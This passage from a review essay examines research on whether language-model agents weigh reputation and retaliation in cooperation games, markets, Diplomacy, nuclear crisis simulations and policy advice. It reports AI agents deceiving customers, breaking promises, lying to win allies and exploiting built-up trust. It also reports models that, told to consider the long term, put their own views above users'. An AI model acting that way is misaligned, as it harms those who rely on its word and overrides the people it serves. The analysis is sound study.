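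These results show that models can judge others by their record. Sarker and colleagues did not measure whether any party showed restraint to keep its own score high.

### How the donation game works

The donation game rules out direct reciprocity, so that only reputation can make cooperation worthwhile. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a version with these steps:

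1. The game pairs two agents at random and makes one of them the donor.
2. The donor either pays 1 point to give the recipient 5, or does nothing.
3. In the next round, the two agents swap roles and each meets a new partner. No pair ever meets twice.

A recipient can therefore never repay its donor. If nobody else learns what the donor did, a donor who gives loses 1 point and gets nothing back, so a self-interested donor refuses. If everyone learns, later donors can refuse to help anyone who has refused before. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it gives a donor a reason to help a stranger.

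Call the cost of giving c, the benefit to the recipient b, and the weight on the next round δ. A donor who always gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. The total is

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²)

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, so giving is at least as good as refusing when δ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 for these payoffs. Zhu and colleagues proved that cooperation is also possible at this threshold when only the recipient sees the donor's choice, provided that recipients report it truthfully. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the players know which round is last.

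Reputation is harder to judge when a refusal is justified. If agents only count refusals, a donor who withholds help from a known defector damages its own reputation. Under more sophisticated norms, agents therefore also consider whom the donor refused. A country that raises tariffs to punish a treaty-breaker has the same problem, because an outsider who sees only the higher tariffs may think the punishing country broke the treaty.

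### Do agents give more when others will hear about it?

Zhu and colleagues ran the game with and without gossip. With gossip, the recipient published a message about the donor, and all agents could read the log of earlier messages. The table shows how often eight models gave when the prompt said that the game would continue indefinitely:

| Model | Type | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
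|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

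A far-sighted agent should give in the two gossip conditions where δ is above 0.2 and refuse in the other two. o4-mini matched this almost exactly, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek came close. GPT-4o mini gave more when others would hear about it, but it kept giving even when future payoffs counted for too little to make giving worthwhile. LLaMA almost stopped giving at δ = 0.5, even though giving is still worthwhile there.

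Gossip makes the donor's choice public, which gives the donor a reputation to protect. It also tells the donor about the recipient's reputation, which the donor can use in deciding whether to give. Changing δ helps separate these effects because donors could read the messages at every value of δ. A donor that only rewarded well-regarded partners would therefore have had little reason to stop giving when δ was 0.1. o4-mini did stop, which suggests that it had been giving to protect its own reputation. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can protect a reputation.

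When the prompt announced the last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip, while some chat models often gave. Each condition had only five runs, and the reported scores imply that each agent was a donor only four times per run.

The agents also used what they learned about others. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused, the others became less willing to help it as the rounds went on. Two other intruders refused everyone, praised each other and spread false criticism, but agents running on most of the models still outscored them. After a refusal, about three-quarters of the reasoning models' messages were criticism, while about three-quarters of the chat models' messages were neutral.

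### What happens when agents can drop their partners

A country that distrusts another can trade elsewhere. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built this option into RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of interacting agents. They tested it with 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some with public-spirited preferences and others with selfish ones.

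After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, gave it a score from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep it as a contact. It could also gossip about the partner, and it assessed how others probably saw its own conduct. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The figures are average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment |
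|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a large difference, but removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points. So the agents seem to have relied mostly on their own experience with a partner, which is closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity. Gossip may also have carried few warnings, because about 90% of the gossip analysed, which came from the energy-saving scenario, was positive.

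Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off defectors, so they clearly used reputations, but it is less clear whether they also protected their own. Cooperation could have risen because defectors ran out of partners, or because agents stopped defecting to avoid losing partners. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the version without reputations removed agents' assessments of both others and themselves.

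The game's conditions may matter as much as the model. GPT-4o mini cooperated 9% of the time here without reputations or gossip, but nearly 90% of the time in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with the same payoffs.

### Do sellers stay honest to protect their ratings?

A seller who knows a product's quality before the buyer does has an obvious opportunity to cheat. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated such a market, called TruthMarketTwin, with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Each of the five runs per condition lasted ten rounds. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers could choose only what to make, how many to list and how to describe them:

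| Product | Cost to seller | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, sold as good | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Poor, sold as poor | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Poor, sold as good | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller. With ratings alone, sellers sold poor products as good ones an average of 45.8 times per run, about 13% of all sales. Lei and colleagues conclude that the sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system.

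The same figure could instead indicate restraint. Buyers had so much money that every product sold, whatever the seller's rating, so a bad rating did not reduce sales. A seller could earn $54 a round by passing off nine poor products as good, compared with $16 from four good ones. The paper's analysis shows that a seller that understood this and cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale. But sellers were told in the prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers. They may have been protecting a rating they wrongly believed was valuable, or they may have been inclined towards honesty. Running the same market without ratings could help distinguish these explanations.

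The researchers also report that all sellers said they would cheat when asked to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted. Their reasoning in the actual market offers some support for this result, because deception became a more common theme in the last three rounds. That pattern fits sellers who had been protecting a rating until it was about to lose its value.

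In another condition, sellers could back a claim of good quality with an $8 stake, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Sales of poor products advertised as good fell to 14.0 per run, about 3%. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale, so the penalty resembles authorised retaliation more than a loss of trust.

A newer model showed little restraint in a market for expert services. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers for 16 rounds. Like a dishonest mechanic, an expert could give a customer with a serious problem a cheap fix that would not solve it. In some markets, customers could recognise experts they had met before but could not share this information with each other.

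When experts were recognisable, this kind of fraud fell from nearly 100% of serious cases to 87%. Recognisability made almost no difference in markets where customers could also verify which treatment they had received. Among people in an earlier experiment, it reduced fraud from 73% to 64% without verification and from 53% to 36% with it. Because the players knew which round was last, standard theory predicts that experts will not restrain themselves, so the result is not evidence of short-sightedness.

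The experts also had little reason to protect their reputations, because customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. In markets without verification where the prompt told experts to maximise their own payoff, customers who could recognise individual experts earned a combined $55 over the 16 rounds, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out.

### What an adviser would have to think of unprompted

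In each experiment, the designers supplied at least part of the reputation system:

| Study | Ability tested | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sarker and colleagues | Using | Trust scores, sometimes with instructions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both | A public log and a notice that others would read it |
| Ren and colleagues | Using; protecting unclear | Requests to assess partners and decide whether to keep them |
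| Lei and colleagues | Protecting, but unclear | Public ratings and a hint that they might attract buyers |
| Erlei and Meub | Both, with private records | Stable names and each player's own history |

The donation game gave the model the most explicit cues about reputation. Zhu and colleagues' prompt described the model as a "self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent" and told each donor that a permanent public message would follow. The results for o4-mini therefore show that a model can weigh its reputation when the prompt points out that others are watching, but the minister's question about steel may not mention the third country.

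In Sarker and colleagues' study, agents without trust scores could still see how everyone had voted in recent rounds of the same game, yet they discussed the proposer's credibility in only about 2% of their votes. With scores in the prompt, Grok judged the proposer in at least 91% of votes and Gemini in 20–63%. A model can therefore be given evidence about a party's reliability and rarely mention it. However, these agents were voting on a deal, and a model asked for policy advice might reason more broadly.

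States are also less sure of an audience than the agents, who could all read about a refusal in the public log. Scholars disagree about how much third countries care about a breach that did not harm them. Each experiment also tested only one kind of conduct at a time, so the agents never had to decide whether a state that breaks a steel agreement is less likely to honour an aluminium agreement or a military alliance. Ren and colleagues recorded the setting and role behind each reputation because someone can be reliable in one and unreliable in another, but they did not test whether agents applied a judgement from one setting to another.

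A closer test would give a model several versions of the steel question, all without mentioning reputation. One version could include a third country about to sign a valuable agreement, and another could add that this country will never learn of the tariff. The neighbour's likely retaliation would be the same in every version. An adviser that takes reputation into account should be more cautious when the third country will find out, and should explain why.

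## What do language models do when they act for states?

Researchers have also put models in charge of simulated countries, where they set tariffs, promise to support allies and decide whether to attack. These simulations resemble the minister's situation more than a donation game does. They vary in whether a country can break a promise and whether anyone can respond when it does.

### Trade deals that a simulator carries out

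Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), in *TradeWar*, built a simulation of six countries that trade with each other for five years, or 20 quarters. Each country has import and export targets that the others cannot see. Negotiations open only in the first quarter of each year, and a deal goes through these steps:

1. Two countries bargain for up to 50 rounds over tariffs and over how much of a product one will buy from the other.
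2. If they agree, software turns the deal into exact terms and rejects any that are impossible, such as a tariff on a product the two countries do not trade. Both countries then decide whether to sign.
3. At the end of each quarter, the simulator works out how much each exporter can deliver and updates every country's growth, inflation, unemployment and trade balance.

A country may receive less than a signed deal promises, because an exporter that has promised 100 units but can make only 80 has to ration them among its customers. Deals also affect countries that had no part in them. If a country buys 50% of its steel from one neighbour, 30% from another and 20% from a third, and then promises the third a 40% share, the simulator cuts the other two shares in proportion, to 37.5% and 22.5%.

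The final score, from 0 to 100, combines economic conditions with progress towards the trade targets. Growth and the trade balance count for 20% each, while unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets count for 15% each. In every game, one type of agent ran three countries and a different type ran the other three. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

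| Agent | Negotiations ending in agreement | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Model with a prompt to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC is an agent that Kong and colleagues designed for this simulation. It stores each deal and its economic results, keeps a profile of every counterpart, and makes a plan with a fallback option before negotiating. After each settlement, it writes itself a short lesson. The underlying model never changes, so everything TACTIC learns is in these notes.

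Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. In their results, the rate ranks the five agents in the same order as their scores, but differences in the rate correspond poorly to differences in score. The prompted model agreed more than twice as often as the fixed rules but scored only about 10 points higher. TACTIC agreed only slightly more often than the prompted model but scored almost 12 points higher.

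In one pair of negotiations, for example, a country that exported machinery was 24% short of its export target. The shortfall was still 21% at the end of the year when the country settled for broad promises of market access, but it fell to 10% when the country negotiated a specific share of its partner's purchases and a limited tariff cut.

### How much did TACTIC learn?

TACTIC improved as it played 20 games in a row against the prompted model. Its average score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. In an early game, it asked a partner to buy more of its vehicles and got almost nothing. In a later game, it offered a modest deal on machinery, which the partner signed.

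Learning probably accounts for only part of the 15-point rise. A version of TACTIC with no memory of earlier games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. It could not have learned from those games, so the later ones may have been easier, or the improvement may have been due to chance. Both versions played the same sequence of games, so the 8-point gap between them at the end is a better estimate of how much memory helped TACTIC.

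That gain is a form of foresight, because TACTIC became better at choosing deals that had good effects after they were signed. Step-by-step prompting did not produce the same gain. An adviser built on a small model might therefore need a record of how past agreements turned out, as well as instructions to consider the consequences.

### Can a country break its word in TradeWar?

Foreseeing a deal's effects is different from foreseeing how others would respond to a breach. In TradeWar, the simulator carries out the signed terms, so an exporter never chooses whether to deliver what it promised. It delivers less only if it lacks the capacity.

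Tariffs may be an exception. The published rules let a country change its own import barriers without anyone's consent and do not exempt a tariff it has just agreed to cut, so a country could apparently sign a concession and then withdraw it. Kong and colleagues do not report whether any agent did so, and they leave renegotiable commitments to later work. Counting such reversals and checking whether partners then offered worse terms would bring the simulation much closer to the minister's decision.

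TACTIC keeps a trust score for each counterpart, which falls when the counterpart delivers less than it promised. The score does not distinguish a counterpart that cheated from one that ran out of capacity. Ignoring this difference may be sensible for an importer that only wants its goods, but it would be a mistake for a government deciding whom to punish.

The scoring also limits which outcomes the agents had reason to consider. An agent's reward for each quarter is the change in its score, so its rewards over 20 quarters add up to its final score minus its starting score. A country could therefore spend four years in a tariff war without lowering its total reward, provided its economy had recovered by the last quarter. Any harm after the fifth year would not count.

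### How people play a tariff game

*Trade Wars as Strategic Games* (Corbett, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Comillas Pontifical University, used a simpler tariff game in which either side could break cooperation at any time. Twenty volunteers acted as countries and chose between a low and a high tariff, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each person played ten rounds with each of three partners in turn, and knew in advance when each set would end.

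Participants chose the low tariff in 48.7% of their 600 decisions, although backward induction predicts that they never would. They reciprocated, choosing the low tariff 64.2% of the time after a partner had done so and 33.6% of the time after a partner had chosen the high one. This difference is large, but the statistical test overstates its certainty because it treats the decisions as independent even though they came from only 20 people.

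Corbett also tested reputation. Before meeting a second or third partner, participants learned how often that person had chosen each tariff in the previous set. They opened with the low tariff 53.3% of the time against partners who had mostly cooperated and 40.0% against those who had mostly defected. Only ten of the 40 openings were against partners who had mostly defected, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

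The volunteers' cooperation fell to 38.3% in the tenth round, its lowest level, although the overall decline towards the end was not statistically significant. That rate is between those of the two models in the last round of Affonso's games, which used the same payoffs without the trade framing. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. The volunteers had no money at stake and no voters to answer to, so their choices are weak evidence of how governments behave.

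### A security game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026) moved from tariffs to war in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma: attacking a passive rival was best, then peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while passive. The game ended at the first attack or after ten peaceful periods.

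In the baseline, the agents were told only that the number of periods was unknown. Three variations each made one change: adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents exchange public messages. Each model played 20 games per version, for a total of 320. The table shows how many ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

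| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Ten periods, announced | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

A high rate of war in the baseline does not show that a model was short-sighted. Because an attack ended the game, no agent could punish an attacker or forgive one. The prompt also ranked the payoffs without giving numbers, so nobody can calculate how likely another period had to be for peace to be worthwhile. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 5 points, each peaceful period is worth 3, and there is nothing to earn after a war. Peace is then the better choice if the probability of another period exceeds 0.4. If each peaceful period is worth only 2 points, the threshold is 0.6. Both sets of payoffs fit the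 prompt's ranking.

GPT-5 often justified an immediate attack as a precaution that ruled out the worst outcome. That argument concerns the present period, but even a patient player should attack if it expects its rival to attack. Of the 52 wars in the baseline, 51 began in the first period, before either side had a record for the other to judge.

### Why did every game with a known end lead to war?

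Announcing when the game would end had the largest effect. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the baseline but went to war in all 20 games when told there would be ten periods. This change matches the prediction that cooperation unravels when players know when the game will end, and neither one-shot reasoning nor agreeableness predicts it. The models often wrote out the backward induction.

Their argument was less secure than they made it sound. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players continue after a defection. Here an attacker gave up every later period, which can make it worth waiting even when the end is known. Consider two sets of payoffs that both fit the prompt, again with nothing to earn after a war:

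| | Surprise attack | Peace | Mutual attack | Attacked while passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In both cases, each side attacks in the tenth and final period. In the ninth, an agent with a peaceful rival can attack for 5 points, or keep the peace and fight in the tenth. Waiting earns 3 + 1 = 4 points in case A, so the agent attacks and peace unravels. In case B, waiting earns 4 + 2 = 6 points, so two agents that trust each other can stay at peace until the tenth period.

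The prompt did not say which case applied, but Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only rational strategy, and GPT-5 wrote that attacking was at least as good as waiting in every period. They seem to have applied a familiar textbook result to a game with different rules. An adviser could make a similar mistake by telling the minister that an agreement with an expiry date is already worthless.

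The 100% figure also looks more extreme than it is, because a single attack in ten periods counts as war. By the same standard, most of Corbett's tariff games would count as wars too. Participants chose the low tariff in 23 of their 60 decisions in the tenth round, so both players cooperated in at most 11 of the 30 pairs that round. At least 19 pairs (63%) had a defection, and the true number is probably higher.

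### Were more agents or fewer words to blame?

Chupilkin relates the effect of a third agent to an old debate in international relations over whether a world with several great powers is less stable than one with two. Some of the effect would occur even if no agent became more aggressive, because each added agent is another that might attack. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacked half the time, two of them would go to war in 75% of games and three in 87.5%. The observed rate with three was 95%. Claude Sonnet's rise from 0% to 30% is better evidence that the third agent changed a model's behaviour, since adding another agent that never attacks would not cause any wars.

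Letting the agents exchange messages reduced the rate of war from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and trust, and the agents did use messages for these purposes. For example, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise attack.

Most of the reduction in wars seems to have come from the agents knowing that they would be able to talk, or simply from their reading about communication in the prompt. As Chupilkin describes the design, agents could read each other's messages only from the following period onwards. Yet 33 of the 34 wars with communication began in the first period, compared with 51 of 52 in the baseline, so almost all of the reduction came from choices the agents made before they had read any messages. Zheng and colleagues similarly found more cooperation after a mere mention of possible future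 rounds.

### Promises in the board game Diplomacy

The game Diplomacy gives players many more chances to break their word and face the consequences. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. Attacks usually need another unit's support, so players depend on promises that no rule enforces.

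Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with planning algorithms and was trained on games between people, reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy in 2022. It is now mainly of historical interest, because *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general-purpose models can complete full games without special training.

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, at 35.2%, and Kimi K2 the most, at 51.2%. The rates varied greatly with the kind of promise:

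| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic cost of each promise and broke the ones that most restricted their freedom. But incompetence could produce a similar pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but must write a specific, valid order to support an ally. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and the models were particularly weak at support orders. Duffy and colleagues count a failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason.

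Broken promises not to attack are harder to excuse in this way. Kimi K2 broke about half of such promises and Gemini about a fifth, so the models probably did differ in how much a partner could rely on them. The judging was imperfect, however. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

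The study does not follow what happened to countries after they broke promises. To learn whether a broken promise damaged France's reputation, for example, researchers would need to compare how the victim and the other powers treated France before and after. Duffy and colleagues recorded how players rated each other, from ally to enemy, but these ratings usually fell as a country grew stronger, whether or not it had kept its promises.

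OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations for its size. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the researchers removed all communication. When players could talk, the gap was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The gap may have been smaller with communication because o3 hesitated to seize territory from its friends, which would have lowered its score, but the researchers did not test this directly.

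Another experiment tested whether a country could overcome a bad reputation just by talking. The researchers set up a position where all six other powers, each played by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to win them over. Sincere apologies and lies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A player that judged Turkey by its record would have waited to see whether Turkey's conduct changed.

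### Credibility in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games between two nuclear powers, and made each country's record of keeping its word part of the game. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose its real action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory.

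Announcements became visible only after both sides had acted, so they could not serve as warnings about the current turn. But each model received a list of its rival's last five announcements and actions, with a note wherever the rival had gone much further than it had announced. The worst cases stayed on the list longer.

| Model | Did roughly what it announced | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
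| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

In line with these differences, the models rated the immediate credibility of GPT-5.2 and Claude as high about half the time, and Gemini's as high only 21% of the time.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

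The measure may have created some of that contrast. Payne placed the options on a scale that runs up to 1,000 and counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement. The milder options are close together, so a country that announced it would recall its ambassador (10) and then sent troops on a border incursion (50) would have counted as a match. A country that announced a nuclear threat (350) and then went one step further, to a limited nuclear strike (450), would not have.

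### Did the models exploit their reputations?

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of the games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced, and Gemini cited this habit on turn 19 when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets. One of the random accidents built into the simulation then turned these strikes into all-out nuclear war.

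This resembles the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a calculating player behaves well until few rounds remain. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended it. The model's private reasoning on that turn mentioned the approaching end and the territory it was losing, which would have been reason enough to escalate even without a reputation to exploit.

The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines. In some of those with deadlines, the models were told that defeat would destroy their government, or that the side that struck first would probably survive. The games without a deadline had a known maximum of 40 turns, so they were not open-ended. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the rest of the scenario.

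Reputation seems to have had little effect on whether threats worked. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival stepped back after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and tended to do more than it had threatened. The rival stepped back after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. The models could describe a rival's credibility accurately and still respond to its threats in much the same way whether or not it was credible. Similarly, in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, Grok could identify whom to distrust but did not act on it.

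Eight of the 30 options involved withdrawal or accommodation, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest choice they made was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis. Payne suggests they may have regarded any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

The prompts gave the models good reason to consider reputation. According to one scenario, three allies were watching and would reconsider their commitments if the state appeared weak. According to another, a declining power would face challenges from around the world if it backed down. When Claude wrote that every rival would notice if it gave way, it was largely repeating its instructions. The watching countries existed only in the text, so no ally could leave and no new challenger could appear. The games therefore did not test whether a damaged reputation had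 consequences.

These prompts also concern a reputation for resolve rather than for keeping agreements. If the neighbour retaliated against the steel tariff, a model might recommend holding firm to avoid looking weak, or returning to the agreed ceiling to keep the third country's trust.

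## What do language models recommend when asked for policy advice?

In the simulations, models chose moves for imaginary states, but an adviser answers a question that somebody else has written. The wording of that question can greatly affect the answer, as an episode from April 2025 shows.

### The tariff formula

When the United States announced its new tariffs that month, the White House published a formula full of Greek letters. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, explains that two of the letters cancel out, because the White House set them at 0.25 and 4, and their product is 1. What remains, once the result is halved, is simple arithmetic:

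tariff = ½ × (US imports from a country − US exports to it) / US imports from it

Suppose a country sells the United States $100 billion of goods a year and buys $40 billion in return. The American deficit with that country is $60 billion, or 60% of imports from it, and the formula halves this to give a tariff of 30%. The formula doesn't include the country's own tariffs, although the White House described the calculation as a measure of the country's trade barriers. A country with this trade balance would therefore face a 30% tariff even if it had no tariffs of its own.

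Social media users soon noticed that chatbots proposed much the same formula. Roberts cites a report in The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all did so when users asked for an "easy" fix for trade deficits that would give American producers "an even playing field". But *Were the White House's Tariffs Calculations Done By AI?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that when the economist Wojtek Kopczuk asked ChatGPT for tariffs that would balance the deficit, it divided the deficit by total trade instead of imports. In the example above, that would give 43% before any halving.

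The claim that the White House used a chatbot remains unconfirmed. Crouse notes that the White House had made no statement about it. The resemblance is weak evidence, because dividing a deficit by imports is an obvious shortcut that an official could also think of. People also ran these tests after the announcement, so a chatbot with web search might have found the formula online.

### Was this one-shot reasoning?

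The formula has no term for retaliation, but that may not mean the chatbots were short-sighted. The users had already chosen the goal of a smaller deficit with each country and had asked for an easy way to reach it, so a far-sighted economist might have given them the same formula.

The formula is a poor answer even for a single round, because a large country's optimal tariff does not depend on the trade balance. If the foreign supply elasticity were 4 everywhere, the optimal tariff would be 25% on every partner, but the formula gives 30% in the example and 0% for a country whose trade with the United States is balanced. The chatbots therefore seem to have answered the question as posed, without working out what would benefit the United States most, now or later.

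An unprompted warning about retaliation would have been a better sign of foresight. Neither Roberts nor Crouse reports whether the chatbots gave one.

Models gave nearly the opposite advice when researchers asked whether tariffs were a good idea. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether raising tariffs on most imports would benefit society. All four opposed raising tariffs and supported keeping them low. Most economists favour free trade, so the models may have been repeating a common view without working through the consequences. Still, a minister who asks only how to calculate a tariff may not learn that the same model would advise against having one.

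### Present preferences and long-term interests

Fulay and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model serves people's long-term interests instead of their present preferences. They borrowed two terms from political theory. A delegate votes as the people it represents would, while a trustee uses its own judgement about what is good for them. An adviser faces a similar choice when a minister wants a tariff that is likely to do harm later.

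The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. They chose 15 issues and worded each in two opposite ways. Experts disagree about ten of them, including immigration and the minimum wage, but largely agree about the other five: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination.

As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the voter would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, from 0 to 100. A formula then turned these scores into a vote. In one version, the model gave a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome, and the formula combined them using a weight w:

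value of an outcome = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored rejecting it at 75 and 50. If w is the weight on the short term and 1 − w the weight on the long term, the proposal is worth 70 − 15w to her and its rejection 50 + 25w. The trustee therefore votes for the proposal if w is below 0.5 and against it if w is above 0.5. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote no.

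Another version collected scores for six five-year periods and could give later periods less weight, much as a discount factor does in a repeated game.

For tariffs, the switch from delegate to a trustee focused on the long term had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Opposed higher tariffs, as delegate | Opposed higher tariffs, as trustee | Supported low tariffs, as delegate | Supported low tariffs, as trustee |
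|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 63% | 99% | 85% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku | 57% | 91% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 3% | 81% | 100% |

Both Claude models turned firmly against higher tariffs. GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs 97% of the time and to keep them low 100% of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this small model could not produce reliable scores. It also voted almost every time to ban genetically modified food and almost every time to allow it, so it may have favoured whatever proposal it was scoring. Such a model could answer yes both to a minister who asks whether to raise the steel tariff and to a colleague who asks whether to keep it low.

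On most issues where experts agree, the trustees moved closer to the experts. For example, average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the trustees also moved closer to the models' default opinions on issues where experts disagree. On these issues, the four models voted in line with their defaults 57% to 65% of the time as delegates and 72% to 83% of the time as trustees. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

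The change was largest for voters whose politics differed most from the models' defaults, which leaned liberal. On the disputed issues, agreement with the defaults rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

Telling a model to consider the long term can therefore lead it to replace the user's views with its own. On issues where experts agree, the models' default opinions almost always matched the experts', so those issues can't show whether the instruction also made the models more far-sighted.

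The scores also concern the welfare of one voter, and no foreign government can respond. A model could therefore oppose tariffs over a 30-year horizon because they raise prices at home, without ever considering retaliation.

### Cooperation and force in hypothetical disputes

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models what states should do. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 66,473 questions by varying the country names. One hundred scenarios concerned cooperation, divided equally among joining two-country agreements, joining larger ones, breaking agreements and enforcing them. Another hundred concerned the use of force. The models all date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

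All seven models recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time, whether they were advising the United States, Britain, China, Russia or India. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended it most often overall, but the differences between models were not statistically significant.

The models differed much more on the use of force. When the options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended force less often.

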